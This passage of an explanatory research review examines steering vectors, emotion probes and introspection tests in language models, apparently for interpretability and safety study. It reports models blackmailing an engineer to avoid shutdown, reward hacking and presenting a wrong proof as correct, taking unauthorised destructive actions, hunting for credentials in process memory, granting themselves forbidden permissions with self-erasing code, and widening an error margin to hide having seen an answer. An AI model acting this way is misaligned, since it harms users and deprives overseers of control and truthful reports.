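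On an ideal circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

When the researchers replaced the model's activation with successive points on the loop, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. With points on the straight line, probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

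To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far each steered path strayed from it. Lower scores mean more natural outputs:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved paths were about 2.8 times better. The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in a natural order. They did not require the search to follow the activation curve, but its paths fitted that curve better than straight lines did. The fit (R²) was 0.77 against 0.42 for days, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

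*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern when researchers try to shift the mean of a model's predicted distribution over numbers. Straight-line steering produces predictions that don't match the intended distribution, while steering along the fitted curve stays closer to it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) extends the method by learning the curved surface from unlabeled activations.

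These results show that natural-looking activations tend to produce natural-looking outputs, but they don't show that the model uses those activations in further computation. Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, where activations are already close to the output. The edited concept, such as Wednesday, was itself the answer, so the model didn't have to compute anything else from it. They leave editing intermediate quantities to future work. They also haven't tested abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which have no obvious order that researchers could use to draw the curve.

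Researchers may be able to compare steering with natural activations for some emotions. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the Tylenol dose in their prompts from safe to dangerous, the emotion readouts changed. Researchers could average the activations at each dose, fit a curve, and compare steering along it with adding the "terrified" vector. If the curve were nearly straight, an ordinary vector would approximate it reasonably well over that range.

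### What a state test for an emotion vector would require

No experiment described so far applies the criterion of Shih and colleagues to an emotion vector. To do so, researchers would first need a steering strength similar in size to the model's natural variation. Hollowell found a gap of about two standard deviations between matching stories and ordinary text, which gives a rough unit. A better unit would come from two versions of the same prompt, such as the blackmail scenario with and without the threat of shutdown. Researchers would measure how much the "desperate" readout differs between them and add exactly that much to the calmer version.

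We can't use the published steering strengths alone to compare the steering in the Claude experiments with natural variation, because they are given as fractions of the length of the whole residual stream vector. Suppose that length is 100, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 5. That is half the natural variation if the "desperate" readout normally varies by 10, but ten times the natural variation if it varies by 0.5.

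Next, researchers would have to vary which actions could get the model out of its situation. Desperation has no exact update rule, so they would have to base their predictions on what the word means. We might expect a desperate agent to try whatever offers a way out. In one version of the scenario, only blackmail could stop the shutdown, and in another, only a frank appeal to the company's board could. If the vector represents desperation, the same steering should increase blackmail in the first version and appeals in the second. A vector that simply favours threats would increase threats in both.

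Researchers could also test whether steering changes a state that the model keeps up to date. They could steer only on the tokens that describe the threat, then let the model read that Kyle has cancelled the shutdown. If steering changed such a state, its effect should shrink more after this news than after an irrelevant message of the same length. Steering throughout the task, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in the blackmail evaluation, cannot test this because the vector is still being added after the threat has gone.

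In the counterpart of the conflicting continuation, researchers would take the "desperate" component of activations from a story in which a desperate character begs for mercy and copy it into the list-summing task. If Claude then begged, the component would be carrying the story's continuation. If Claude looked harder for a shortcut through the tests, that would be better evidence for a state that the model applies to its current situation.

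Peiris's objection would still apply to a vector that passed all these tests, because we would expect the same results in every scenario whether the vector represented threatening situations or desperation.

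## Delayed choices and self-reports: what a steered model does and says

In the blackmail and coding experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues kept adding the emotion vector while Claude wrote. The vector could therefore have affected Claude's decision indirectly, through the text. Steering changes the words a model writes, those words stay in its context, and the model may react to them as it would if a person had typed them. To test whether steering has any other lasting effect, researchers have to stop steering before the model decides and keep the text identical in the steered and unsteered runs.

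### Two meaningless zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered seven open models with a single vector for valence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote short first-person passages: 56 for each of four pleasant states (such as relief and serenity) and four unpleasant states (such as dread and weariness), plus 96 neutral passages. The vector is the difference between the mean activations on the pleasant and unpleasant passages, after removing the ten directions along which activations on the neutral passages vary most.

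Each session had four steps:

1. Draw two labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and choose one at random as the steered zone.
2. Tell the model twelve times which zone it is in, six times for each, and ask for a few sentences about its experience there.
3. Add the valence vector, at a dose between −1 and +1, only during the turns about the steered zone.
4. Switch steering off and ask the model which zone it will continue in.

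The researchers measured preference by the choice margin,

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone),

which is positive if the model favours the steered zone. A difference of 1 on this scale is called a nat, and it multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

At this point, the words in the transcript could still explain the model's choice. Under negative steering, OLMo 2 32B, the model that Berg and Kaiser studied most closely, described its zone as "downright terrifying" and the other as vibrant and lively. Anyone who read that transcript would choose the lively zone, even without being steered.

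To separate the two influences, the researchers used the KV cache, the model's stored results for earlier tokens, which can keep traces of a vector that somebody was adding at the time. They ran the finished transcript through the model again without steering, which produced a new cache for exactly the same words. The margin with this rebuilt cache measures what they call the text channel. The rest is the hidden-state channel:

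hidden-state effect = m(original cache) − m(rebuilt cache)

Across 300 sessions with OLMo, both rose with the dose. The words alone moved the choice, and the original cache moved it further.

### The version with no steered text

A steered model had still written those words, so the hidden effect might have depended on some match between the cache and the text. In a stricter design, the model wrote all twelve passages without steering. The researchers then ran the same transcript through the model at each dose, adding the vector only on the tokens of the steered zone's turns. OLMo's preference for the steered zone still grew with the dose, by about as much as before.

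Berg and Kaiser plot the average effects and print one complete session. In that session, OLMo's margin was 1.78 nats with the unsteered cache and 3.53 with the cache built at full positive dose. The 1.75-nat increase multiplied the odds of the steered zone by about 5.8 and, counting only the two labels, raised its probability from 86% to 97%. OLMo chose that zone either way, because its unsteered passages had already described it as having warm light and the scent of vanilla, and the other zone as having bare, clinical walls. We can't infer the typical size of the effect from one session, but this one shows that a large change in odds need not change the choice.

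Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects in OLMo, centred near zero (8 directions in the first design and 24 in the second). Berg and Kaiser also built vectors for indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow. In the five models with a clear valence effect, these moved the choice less than valence did. They are a harder comparison than random vectors, but not all of them worked as labelled. For example, adding the "indoor" vector to Llama 3.1 8B moved its answer 5.68 nats towards "outdoor" when it was asked to choose between the two words.

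The full dose was large, at 30% of the residual stream's typical length in OLMo and 60% in Llama. But the researchers tried weaker doses in three models and could still detect the effect in each at one thirty-second of the full dose. For OLMo, that is about 1% of the typical length, or roughly a fifth of the strength used in the blackmail table. The effect therefore probably doesn't depend on extreme activations.

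The hidden effect was robust in only five of the seven models, although the abstract describes the result as holding across all seven. The exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. Gemma tended to avoid a zone after any kind of steering, and random directions also affected it strongly, so its choices are weak evidence about valence. Qwen3 32B failed less clearly. After a single visit to each zone, valence moved its choice no more than the strongest random direction did. But when the researchers replaced the passages with empty replies, leaving only the zone labels, valence had a stronger effect than all 24 random directions in every model except Gemma.

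### What the model has stored

To test whether the vector simply makes the steered zone's label a more likely answer to any question, Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If so, positive steering would have made the model name that zone here too, but the effect reversed in every model that had shown one.

The edit stayed the same while the next task changed, as in the move-swap test of Shih and colleagues, and the effect changed as one would expect from the label "valence". This result is better evidence that the vector plays the role its label describes than any single shift in preference, although it supports a broad label such as "good or bad" and not a specific emotion.

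Steering might also have garbled the model's memory of the passages. The researchers asked each model to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word. Accuracy stayed broadly stable in five models but fell at high doses in Gemma and Mistral. So in most models, steering changed how the model valued the zone without much impairing its recall of what it had read about it.

Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the valence as a property of the zone, available to anyone who is choosing, rather than as a memory of how it felt there. The hidden effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit. Steering also affected the model's predictions about what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

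### When the preference appears in training

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser could test when the effect arises. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the preferred reply in each pair. All four checkpoints processed the same transcripts, which the final model had written under steering.

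The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model, grew somewhat after supervised fine-tuning, and was close to its final size after DPO. But the valence vectors computed at each stage were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.995. A probe would therefore have found the valence information in the base model too, although only the later checkpoints used it much when choosing a zone.

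Preference training also made the model respond more to text. The base model barely responded even to visible descriptions of a terrifying place. The stronger response to steering after training therefore doesn't show that the model came to care about its own hidden states. Perhaps DPO mainly taught the model to treat the last question as a request for a choice, and to answer based on how good each zone seems. The stored valence would then affect the answer as the words do, by changing how good a zone seems.

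### Removing steering and seeking it

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo the means to steer itself. They told it that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without explaining what the adjustment did. After two turns under steering, they offered it one tool to apply the adjustment, one to clear it and one to write a status note. They ran 200 conversations in each condition and counted how often the model cleared steering that was active:

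| Imposed steering | Share of turns on which OLMo cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full dose | about 35% |
| Negative, half dose | about 21% |
| Random direction | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

OLMo did not seek positive steering to a similar degree. When the researchers first offered the tools, with steering off, it applied the adjustment in 13.5% of conversations after a full positive dose and in 10% after no steering. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.35). The rate after random steering was 6.5%, so comparing only with random directions would have made it look as though the model sought the positive state.

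The removal rates rule out a general tendency to clear any disturbance. But steering was on while the model decided, so this experiment lacks the main strength of the zone experiments. The negative vector might make words such as "reset" and "clear" more likely, or the model might react to its own gloomy text. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that the design doesn't separate the effects of the text from those of the hidden states. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving the tools meaningless names and varying which one clears the steering.

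In the published removal conversation, OLMo states firmly that it has no experiences and that its functionality is unchanged, then calls the reset tool. Its behaviour and its self-description don't match, so at least one is a poor guide to what steering did.

### Why choices leave felt states open

Berg and Kaiser argue that these models meet several of the criteria scientists use to identify good and bad states in animals. The state shifts the model's choices in proportion to its size and sign, the model acts to escape the bad state, and training on preferences establishes the link. They also say that no behavioural result of this kind can show that a model feels anything.

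One deflationary explanation is that DPO taught the model to associate positive representations with preferred outputs. Berg and Kaiser reply that reinforcement works in much the same way in animals, and nobody concludes from this that an animal's states don't matter to it. The reply is fair, because explaining how a behaviour arises doesn't rule out feeling.

However, the inference to feeling in animals has other support, including nervous systems that resemble ours and a shared evolutionary history. Language models learn from text in which people choose pleasant places and leave unpleasant ones, so we would expect a model to choose the pleasant zone whether or not it felt anything. Its choice is therefore weak evidence either way. The results with other people's visits weaken the case for feeling a little further, because they suggest that the choice depends on how the model evaluates the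 zone and not on anything specific to its own state.

### Asking the model about an injected concept

If a model's choices don't show whether a steering vector matters to it, researchers can ask the model directly. A fluent answer is weak evidence by itself, because models learn from many human descriptions of inner life. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore put a known concept into the model's activations and checked whether its answer reflected that concept.

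For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded Claude's activation on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if Claude answered coherently, said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

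Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With no injection, it never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials, so its false-alarm rate is unlikely to exceed about 3%. A vector that made "yes" more likely could also produce this pattern. Lindsey tested for that by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

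The yes-or-no question matters because steering can produce a correct report without any access to the state. Lindsey gives the example of a model that has already begun "I am thinking about" when a vector pushes it to say "love". The sentence is true, but the model did not detect its state before producing the word. Similarly, if researchers add a "desperate" vector and the model says it feels desperate, the report is weak evidence of introspection. An ocean vector makes "ocean" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes, I detect an injected thought" more likely.

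Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: it would change if the state changed.
- Internality: the model doesn't infer the state by reading its own output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state before or while reporting it, instead of merely putting the state into words.

The injection experiments provide good evidence for the first three, at least in the successful trials. Lindsey says they provide only indirect evidence for the fourth.

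### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Later studies suggest that noticing an injection and naming it depend on different processes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also describes work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect steering and tested them on new concepts. The rates differ widely:

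| Study and model | Claimed detection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | counted only with a correct name | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Rivera and Africa, fine-tuned | up to 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |

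Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates only from responses coherent enough to judge. Zero false alarms in 30 trials would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

When Qwen reported detecting an injected concept but named the wrong one, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses, and that its correct guesses come from ordinary steering, which makes the model more likely to produce the injected word.

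Two further experiments support them. In one, they made the model say the injected word, such as "Bread", before asking the question. This raised correct naming by as much as 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4. In the other, they stopped steering before the model began to answer, and correct naming dropped sharply.

Whether the model really detects an injection depends on the layer. At many layers, a steered Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Even at one of the better layers, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed an injected thought more often than either, so some effect remains after allowing for its tendency to say "yes", but much less than the raw detection rate suggests. In the small models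 tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole increase in reported injections.

### What the vector contains besides the concept

The recipe for these vectors raises another problem. A concept vector is the activation for a word w minus an average over a set of comparison words:

v(w) = a(w) − average of a(x) over the comparison words x

Changing the comparison words changes the average, which shifts v(w) by the same vector for every word w. If the average moves from (2, 1) to (4, 3), the vectors for "ocean" and "justice" both change by (−2, −2). Part of each injected vector therefore comes from the researchers' choice of comparison words. If that shared part triggers the "yes", the model is not detecting the ocean concept.

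A large and varied comparison set should make the average more stable, but it doesn't show which part of the vector produces the report. Researchers could rebuild the vectors with several comparison sets, or inject the shared part alone, and see whether the detection rate stays the same.

Lindsey's other controls offer indirect evidence. At a suitable strength, subtracting the concept vectors worked about as well as adding them, even though subtraction reverses the part they share. This counts against the idea that the shared part simply pushes the model towards "yes". Random vectors had to be longer to have any effect, and even then Claude claimed a detection in only 9 of 100 trials. The concepts Claude named followed no clear pattern with either subtracted or random vectors. These results fit a mechanism that responds to unusual activations, more readily in some directions than in others.

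### Access to a state or a reaction to something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's design, "researchers altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations alone and used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

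Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had detected real injections with very few false alarms, but they often reported injections for these prompts too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injection. Singh and colleagues accept that a model might still register its state correctly and be mistaken only about the cause. But the result shows that answering yes to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is not specific evidence that a model monitors its activations.

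Some researchers set two requirements for a test of introspection in the strong sense. The model's answer must depend on something that the input doesn't reveal, and the model must represent a fact about its own state instead of merely being affected by it. Injecting a steering vector guarantees the first. The second is much harder to establish, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually long could detect many injections without representing the change as a fact about the model's own state.

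The mechanism in real models seems more complex than that rule. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection in open models to many MLP components that respond to several directions. It also finds that removing refusal directions improves detection by about 50%, so ordinary success rates may understate what the models can do. Macar, one of its lead authors, reports that the ability is absent in base models and emerges during preference training, at roughly the stage when Berg and Kaiser found that OLMo began to choose by hidden valence.

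*Latent Introspection* (2026) injects a concept during an earlier part of the conversation, so the model writes nothing while steering is on. Berg and Kaiser cite it as evidence that some open models can detect and identify injected concepts, and that they need the KV cache to do so. Lederman and Mahowald object that the design doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from assigning its word a higher probability, since the cache can also carry forward a bias toward that word.

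### A false report that depends on an internal state

In another experiment, Lindsey had Claude read a sentence and forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, rather than asking about injected thoughts. Claude normally said that it was an accident. Lindsey repeated the conversation, this time injecting the "bread" vector on the tokens of the sentence Claude had read. Claude was then less likely to call the word an accident, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it.

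Injecting a different word's vector controlled for general disturbance. Injecting "bread" after the forced reply, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Claude apparently drew on activations from before the word appeared to judge whether it had intended the word. Since Claude had never chosen "bread", the injection made its report false, as we would expect if those activations served as a record of what it was about to say. Harding's misrepresentation criterion tests for this kind of error, which is better evidence about what the stored state does than a correct guess at an injected word.

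Claude's answers in the first experiment also included claims that nobody could check. When researchers injected vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation", it described emotional reactions to the injection. Lindsey says such details may be made up, because the experiment verifies only that the model detected something and named the right concept.

Theories of consciousness differ on what verified introspection would imply about feeling. Higher-order theories hold that a conscious state requires a representation of that state, so evidence of metacognitive representation would be highly relevant under them. The same evidence could be irrelevant under theories that tie consciousness to biology. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from these results.

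## Unsteered transcripts: what the direction stands for in ordinary use

Lindsey's experiments, like most of the earlier ones, begin with an intervention, but functional significance is a claim about what the model does without one. Suppose adding the "desperate" vector makes Claude blackmail more often, but in unsteered runs the "desperate" readout is just as high when Claude behaves well as when it blackmails. The vector would then not explain why Claude blackmails without steering.

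Unsteered transcripts show which situations raise the readout when nobody is steering the model, which helps researchers judge whether the direction's label fits. But they give only correlations. A tight deadline could raise both the readout and the blackmail rate without either affecting the other, so unsteered readouts are most useful when steering results exist for the same behaviour.

### Desperation before blackmail

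Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the "desperate" readout through one unsteered blackmail transcript, from a version of the scenario in which Kyle is about to restrict Alex's access. The readout stayed at its baseline through the opening emails. It jumped at an email in which Kyle begs someone to keep the affair private, and rose again when the model read that the restrictions would start in less than two hours. It was still high when the model decided to threaten Kyle, which it did in a polite and deniable email. The readout fell afterwards, when the model answered a friendly message from the chief executive.

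The first jump probably reflects Kyle's desperation, since the vectors track whichever character's emotion is relevant at that point. A monitor that raised an alarm there would be reacting to a character in an email. The later readouts are more relevant to the blackmail because by then the model is reasoning about its own predicament.

The team ran each of the six prompts mentioned earlier fifty times. Prompts that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readouts, whether these were measured on the prompt, at the colon after "Assistant", on the fixed opening of the model's reasoning, or as an average over the replies. Fifty runs make each blackmail rate fairly precise, but the first three readouts are identical in every run of a prompt, so their correlations with blackmail are based on only six points. A correlation of 0.8 from six points would have a 95%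 confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98. Measuring at several positions doesn't add much, because all the measurements come from the same six prompts.

A better comparison would use repeated runs of a single prompt. At a blackmail rate of 22%, about 11 of fifty runs would contain blackmail and 39 would not. If the "desperate" readout were higher in those 11 before the model first considered using the affair, differences between prompts could not explain the gap. Averages over whole replies can't show this, because they include the tokens where the model is already planning or writing the threat.

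### Readouts while a task is failing

In one unsteered transcript of the list-summing task, the "desperate" readout followed a similar pattern. It was low while Claude read the task and proposed Python's built-in function. It rose when the tests first failed and again after the second attempt. It was also high when Claude considered using the formula that works only for evenly spaced lists, and when it decided to do so. The readout dropped when the tests passed, rose partway back while Claude checked the result, and then dropped again.

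Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners, describes two longer examples. In one, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" readout climbed as its attempts failed and dropped when the model settled for a trivial case in which the free variables are zero. The model then reworked this approach 56 times, and the readout spiked when the model briefly doubted it would work. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readouts rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

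In the other example, the model needed a command-line tool that returned no output, and it tried the tool 847 times. The "frustrated" readout peaked during the first dozen or so failures, while "desperate" rose gradually. "Sorry" rose towards the end, as the model repeatedly drafted an apology for being unable to answer.

Anthropic reports that high desperation readouts sometimes precede reward hacking. The two transcripts are consistent with desperation contributing to reward hacking, but they can't show how often it does. In the second, a long period of high desperation ended in an apology. To learn whether the readout predicts cheating, researchers would also have to include runs where the model failed the task and honestly reported the failure. If the readout is high in 90% of runs that end in cheating and 90% of runs that end in an honest report, it doesn't help predict which will happen.

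The published curves average the readout over 500 tokens in the first transcript and 2,000 in the second, so they can't show whether desperation rose just before or just after the model thought of a shortcut. The text itself may also have contributed to the readout, because the model wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate".

During training, the model sometimes tried to write one word and repeatedly produced another, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. Averaged over 40 cases, the "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" readouts spiked at the first wrong answer and stayed high until the model recovered. The "safe", "content" and "calm" readouts did the opposite. This average is better evidence of a regular pattern than a single transcript, although the model's text also expressed anger and distress.

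### Positive emotions before destructive actions

In those examples, negative emotions accompanied bad behaviour. Anthropic found the reverse for destructive actions in Claude Code, its coding agent. These actions were hard to undo and the user had not authorised them, such as deleting files or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers cut real internal transcripts just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. The model was generally less destructive when it thought before acting.

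They then steered with emotion vectors and with persona vectors, which are directions computed by comparing activations when a model plays different personalities:

| Vectors | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | less | more |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | more | fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | more | fewer |

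Anthropic calls the emotion results somewhat unexpected. It suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad.

The effect is the rate with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted. This is twice the reversing part defined earlier, so any damage that is the same in both directions cancels out. A comparison with random vectors is still needed, because a random vector can also have opposite effects when its sign changes, but the card doesn't describe one for this experiment. Still, we wouldn't expect the effects of random vectors to depend on whether their names are pleasant. The pattern could partly reflect selection, since the researchers tested many directions and picked out the groups with reliable effects.

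It is also unclear whether the effect comes from valence or arousal. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are calm as well as pleasant, while frustration and paranoia are agitated as well as unpleasant. Steering with "ecstatic" and "gloomy" would help separate the two.

The team next examined otherwise similar transcripts without steering, comparing the turns before a destructive action with the turns before the model paused to think. Positive-emotion readouts were higher before destructive actions, and readouts for negative emotions and careful personas were lower. All three differences match the steering results.

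This is the best unsteered evidence so far, because it compares different outcomes in similar situations and steering independently supports the same conclusion. But in the comparison turns the model took no action at all, destructive or otherwise, so the readouts may only distinguish acting from thinking. Comparing destructive actions with harmless ones would show whether the readouts are related to destruction.

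In a related experiment, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched for them in the memory of a running process. Anthropic steered with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that is active on "unsafe and risky code", and the model searched for credentials less often both when the feature was added and when it was subtracted. The reasons differed. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model pursued the task by ordinary means, and when they added it, the model often refused and called the task unsafe. They could see this difference only by reading the transcripts, since by the earlier arithmetic the rates alone would have suggested general disruption.

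### Which tasks raise which readouts

Sonnet 4.5's preferences between activities depended heavily on valence. Anthropic then had four newer models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks, most based on real use. It used the choices to calculate an Elo rating for each task, and took emotion readouts just before the model began replying to it. The ratings correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43 in all four models, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. For Mythos Preview, the strongest positive correlation was with "awestruck" (0.50) and the strongest negative one was with "indifferent" (−0.61). The researchers conclude that the models represent heightened engagement on preferred tasks, but not necessarily positive feeling.

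This doesn't contradict the Sonnet 4.5 result, because the tasks and readout position differed. The analysis also didn't include steering, so it can't show whether arousal influences the choice. It does show that a correlation with valence on 64 activities, several of them harmful, may not carry over to a more ordinary mix of requests.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview which task was most helpful, the strongest positive correlation was with "desperate" (0.48). A likely explanation is that people in trouble have the most to gain from help, and that the readout reflects their trouble rather than the model finding helpfulness itself desperate.

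### Situations instead of emotions

Peiris thinks this explanation applies much more widely. On this view, the model represents features of its situation, such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is monitoring it, and whether it can undo its actions, and then continues in a way that fits. Emotion vectors pick up part of this because people describe situations in emotional language. They would be a proxy for the situation, and steering with them would work only where the emotion and the situation usually go together.

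Researchers build the "desperate" vector from stories about desperate people, so any direction that correlates with those stories will show up in it, whatever that direction represents. If the model represents something at right angles to all 171 emotion vectors, emotion probes won't detect it.

Peiris then argues that several results fit the situational account better:

- Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet both made Mythos Preview deliberate more and destroy less. Both might put the model into a careful, risk-aware context.
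- In the failed proof, desperation fell once the model had a way forward, even though it was illegitimate. Satisfaction then rose on an answer that was wrong.
- Steering with "desperate" made Sonnet 4.5 cheat without any visible desperation, while subtracting "calm" made it cheat in visible agitation.
- Negative emotions seem to prevent destructive actions but to precede reward hacking, and the idea of functional emotions offers no single account of both.

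### How well the arguments hold up

An emotion can affect behavior without showing in the text. A desperate person can write a careful email, and Claude's blackmail email in the unsteered transcript is polite even though its "desperate" readout is high. The coding transcript in which the model cheats while sounding composed therefore doesn't support the label "desperate", but it isn't strong evidence against it.

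Peiris later writes that desperation steering "changed the output register but not the behavioural outcome", but the note says earlier that it increased reward hacking. The quoted claim is backwards, since the rate on the list-summing task rose from 30% to 100% while the tone of the published transcript stayed calm. The mistake matters because Peiris uses this example to argue that calming a model may not change its behaviour. In Sonnet 4.5, however, adding "calm" cut cheating on that task to zero.

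Steering also counts against the claim that the situation causes both desperation and cheating, with no causal link between the two. The situation was the same in the steered and unsteered runs, yet adding the vector changed how often the model cheated. Peiris can reply that the vector overlaps with a direction for "no options left", and that steering moves the model along both. That is reasonable, but Peiris would have to accept that the vector contains something the model responds to, and the remaining disagreement would be about what to call it.

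Fear can make someone cautious and desperation can make the same person reckless, so it is consistent with functional emotions that paranoia and desperation go with different behaviour. Satisfaction with a wrong proof is also consistent with them, because people are satisfied when they think they have succeeded. Peiris objects that an account which allows any emotion to have any effect is hard to falsify. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that a model continues in whatever way fits its situation. To make either account testable, its supporters would have to predict results in advance.

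Longer deliberation may also be a simpler connection between the two sets of results. If negative emotion vectors make a model deliberate longer, they could prevent rash deletions and give it more time to find a trick when a task has no honest solution. Researchers could check whether steering with the "desperate" vector lengthens the model's reasoning before it cheats. If it does, "keep looking" might be a better label than an emotion or a situation.

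The timing of the readouts partly supports the situational account. In the failed proof, the desperation readout fell when the model committed to a way forward, as Peiris would expect. But in Sonnet 4.5's coding transcript, it was still high after the model had found the formula and decided to use it, and it fell only when the tests passed. In the blackmail transcript, it was high when the model made its decision. If the vector simply meant "no viable path", the readout should have fallen earlier in both of these transcripts, unless the model doubted that the path would work.

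The two accounts also overlap in meaning. Many psychologists think an emotion consists partly of an assessment of one's situation, and having a lot at stake with few options left is close to what "desperate" means. Researchers could distinguish the accounts by giving a model the same impossible puzzle in two prompts, one saying that nothing depends on the answer and the other saying that a patient's treatment does. An equally high readout in both would favour "no viable path", while a readout that rises with the stakes would favour "desperate".

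### What the proposed tests could settle

Peiris proposes combining emotion probes with SAE features on the same transcripts. The main candidates for this are two cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model gave itself forbidden permissions using code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed both cases with SAE features, which indicated concealment and strategic manipulation, and with a tool that translates activations into words. Anthropic did not report emotion readouts for either case.

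The test is much better at measuring what emotion probes miss than at determining what they represent. If emotion readouts stayed flat in these cases while the concealment features were active, a monitor that relied on those readouts would miss some deception. But this wouldn't show that the "desperate" vector has the wrong label, because hiding evidence doesn't have to involve desperation. High readouts wouldn't confirm the label either, because situations and emotions usually occur together.

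The next test compares a feature with emotion vectors and needs no new transcripts. Anthropic found that the ten emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" feature all represented unpleasant, agitated emotions, with cosine similarities of about 0.13 for the top three. Peiris suggests the same comparison for the concealment features. A similarity of 0.13 means only 1.7% of the feature's squared length lies along the emotion vector. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the highest of 171 similarities with random vectors would typically be about 0.04. The overlap is therefore probably real but small, and researchers should expect low similarities for most features.

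The remaining proposals concern failed tasks and war games. If SAE features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" readout rises, or at the same time, Peiris would regard desperation as a correlate and not a cause. Timing alone can't settle that, because a model might consider cheating early and go through with it only once it is desperate. A more direct test would hold the "desperate" readout at its level from before the first failure, leave the rest of the activation alone, and check whether the model still cheats. Peiris accepts that finding the right description of the model's representations would take some kind of intervention.

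### What later system cards add

Anthropic had used both tools together once before the note appeared, on Mythos Preview's answers to questions about its own circumstances. The company checked which SAE features were active on the answers with high negative-emotion readouts. Features for faking and hiding negative states were active on some of them, but mostly where the model was writing about performing contentment, so they may simply have reflected the topic.

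Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes using SAE features to flag training transcripts and emotion probes to study replies about the model's circumstances. The sentences with the highest sadness readouts were mostly flat statements such as "Each session starts fresh". Such statements were seven times as common among these sentences as in the replies overall. This fits the situational account quite well, because the readout was high for sentences about memory loss even though their tone was neutral. It would also fit a sadness that the model does not express.

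In a separate experiment, Anthropic included the kind of control that the destructive-action study lacked. It subtracted vectors for awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour increased. Subtracting vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, also increased misaligned behaviour, though by less. The experiment did not involve emotion vectors, and the steering was strong enough to lower the quality of the output. But it shows that vectors with irrelevant content can shift behaviour in the same way as the vector under study.

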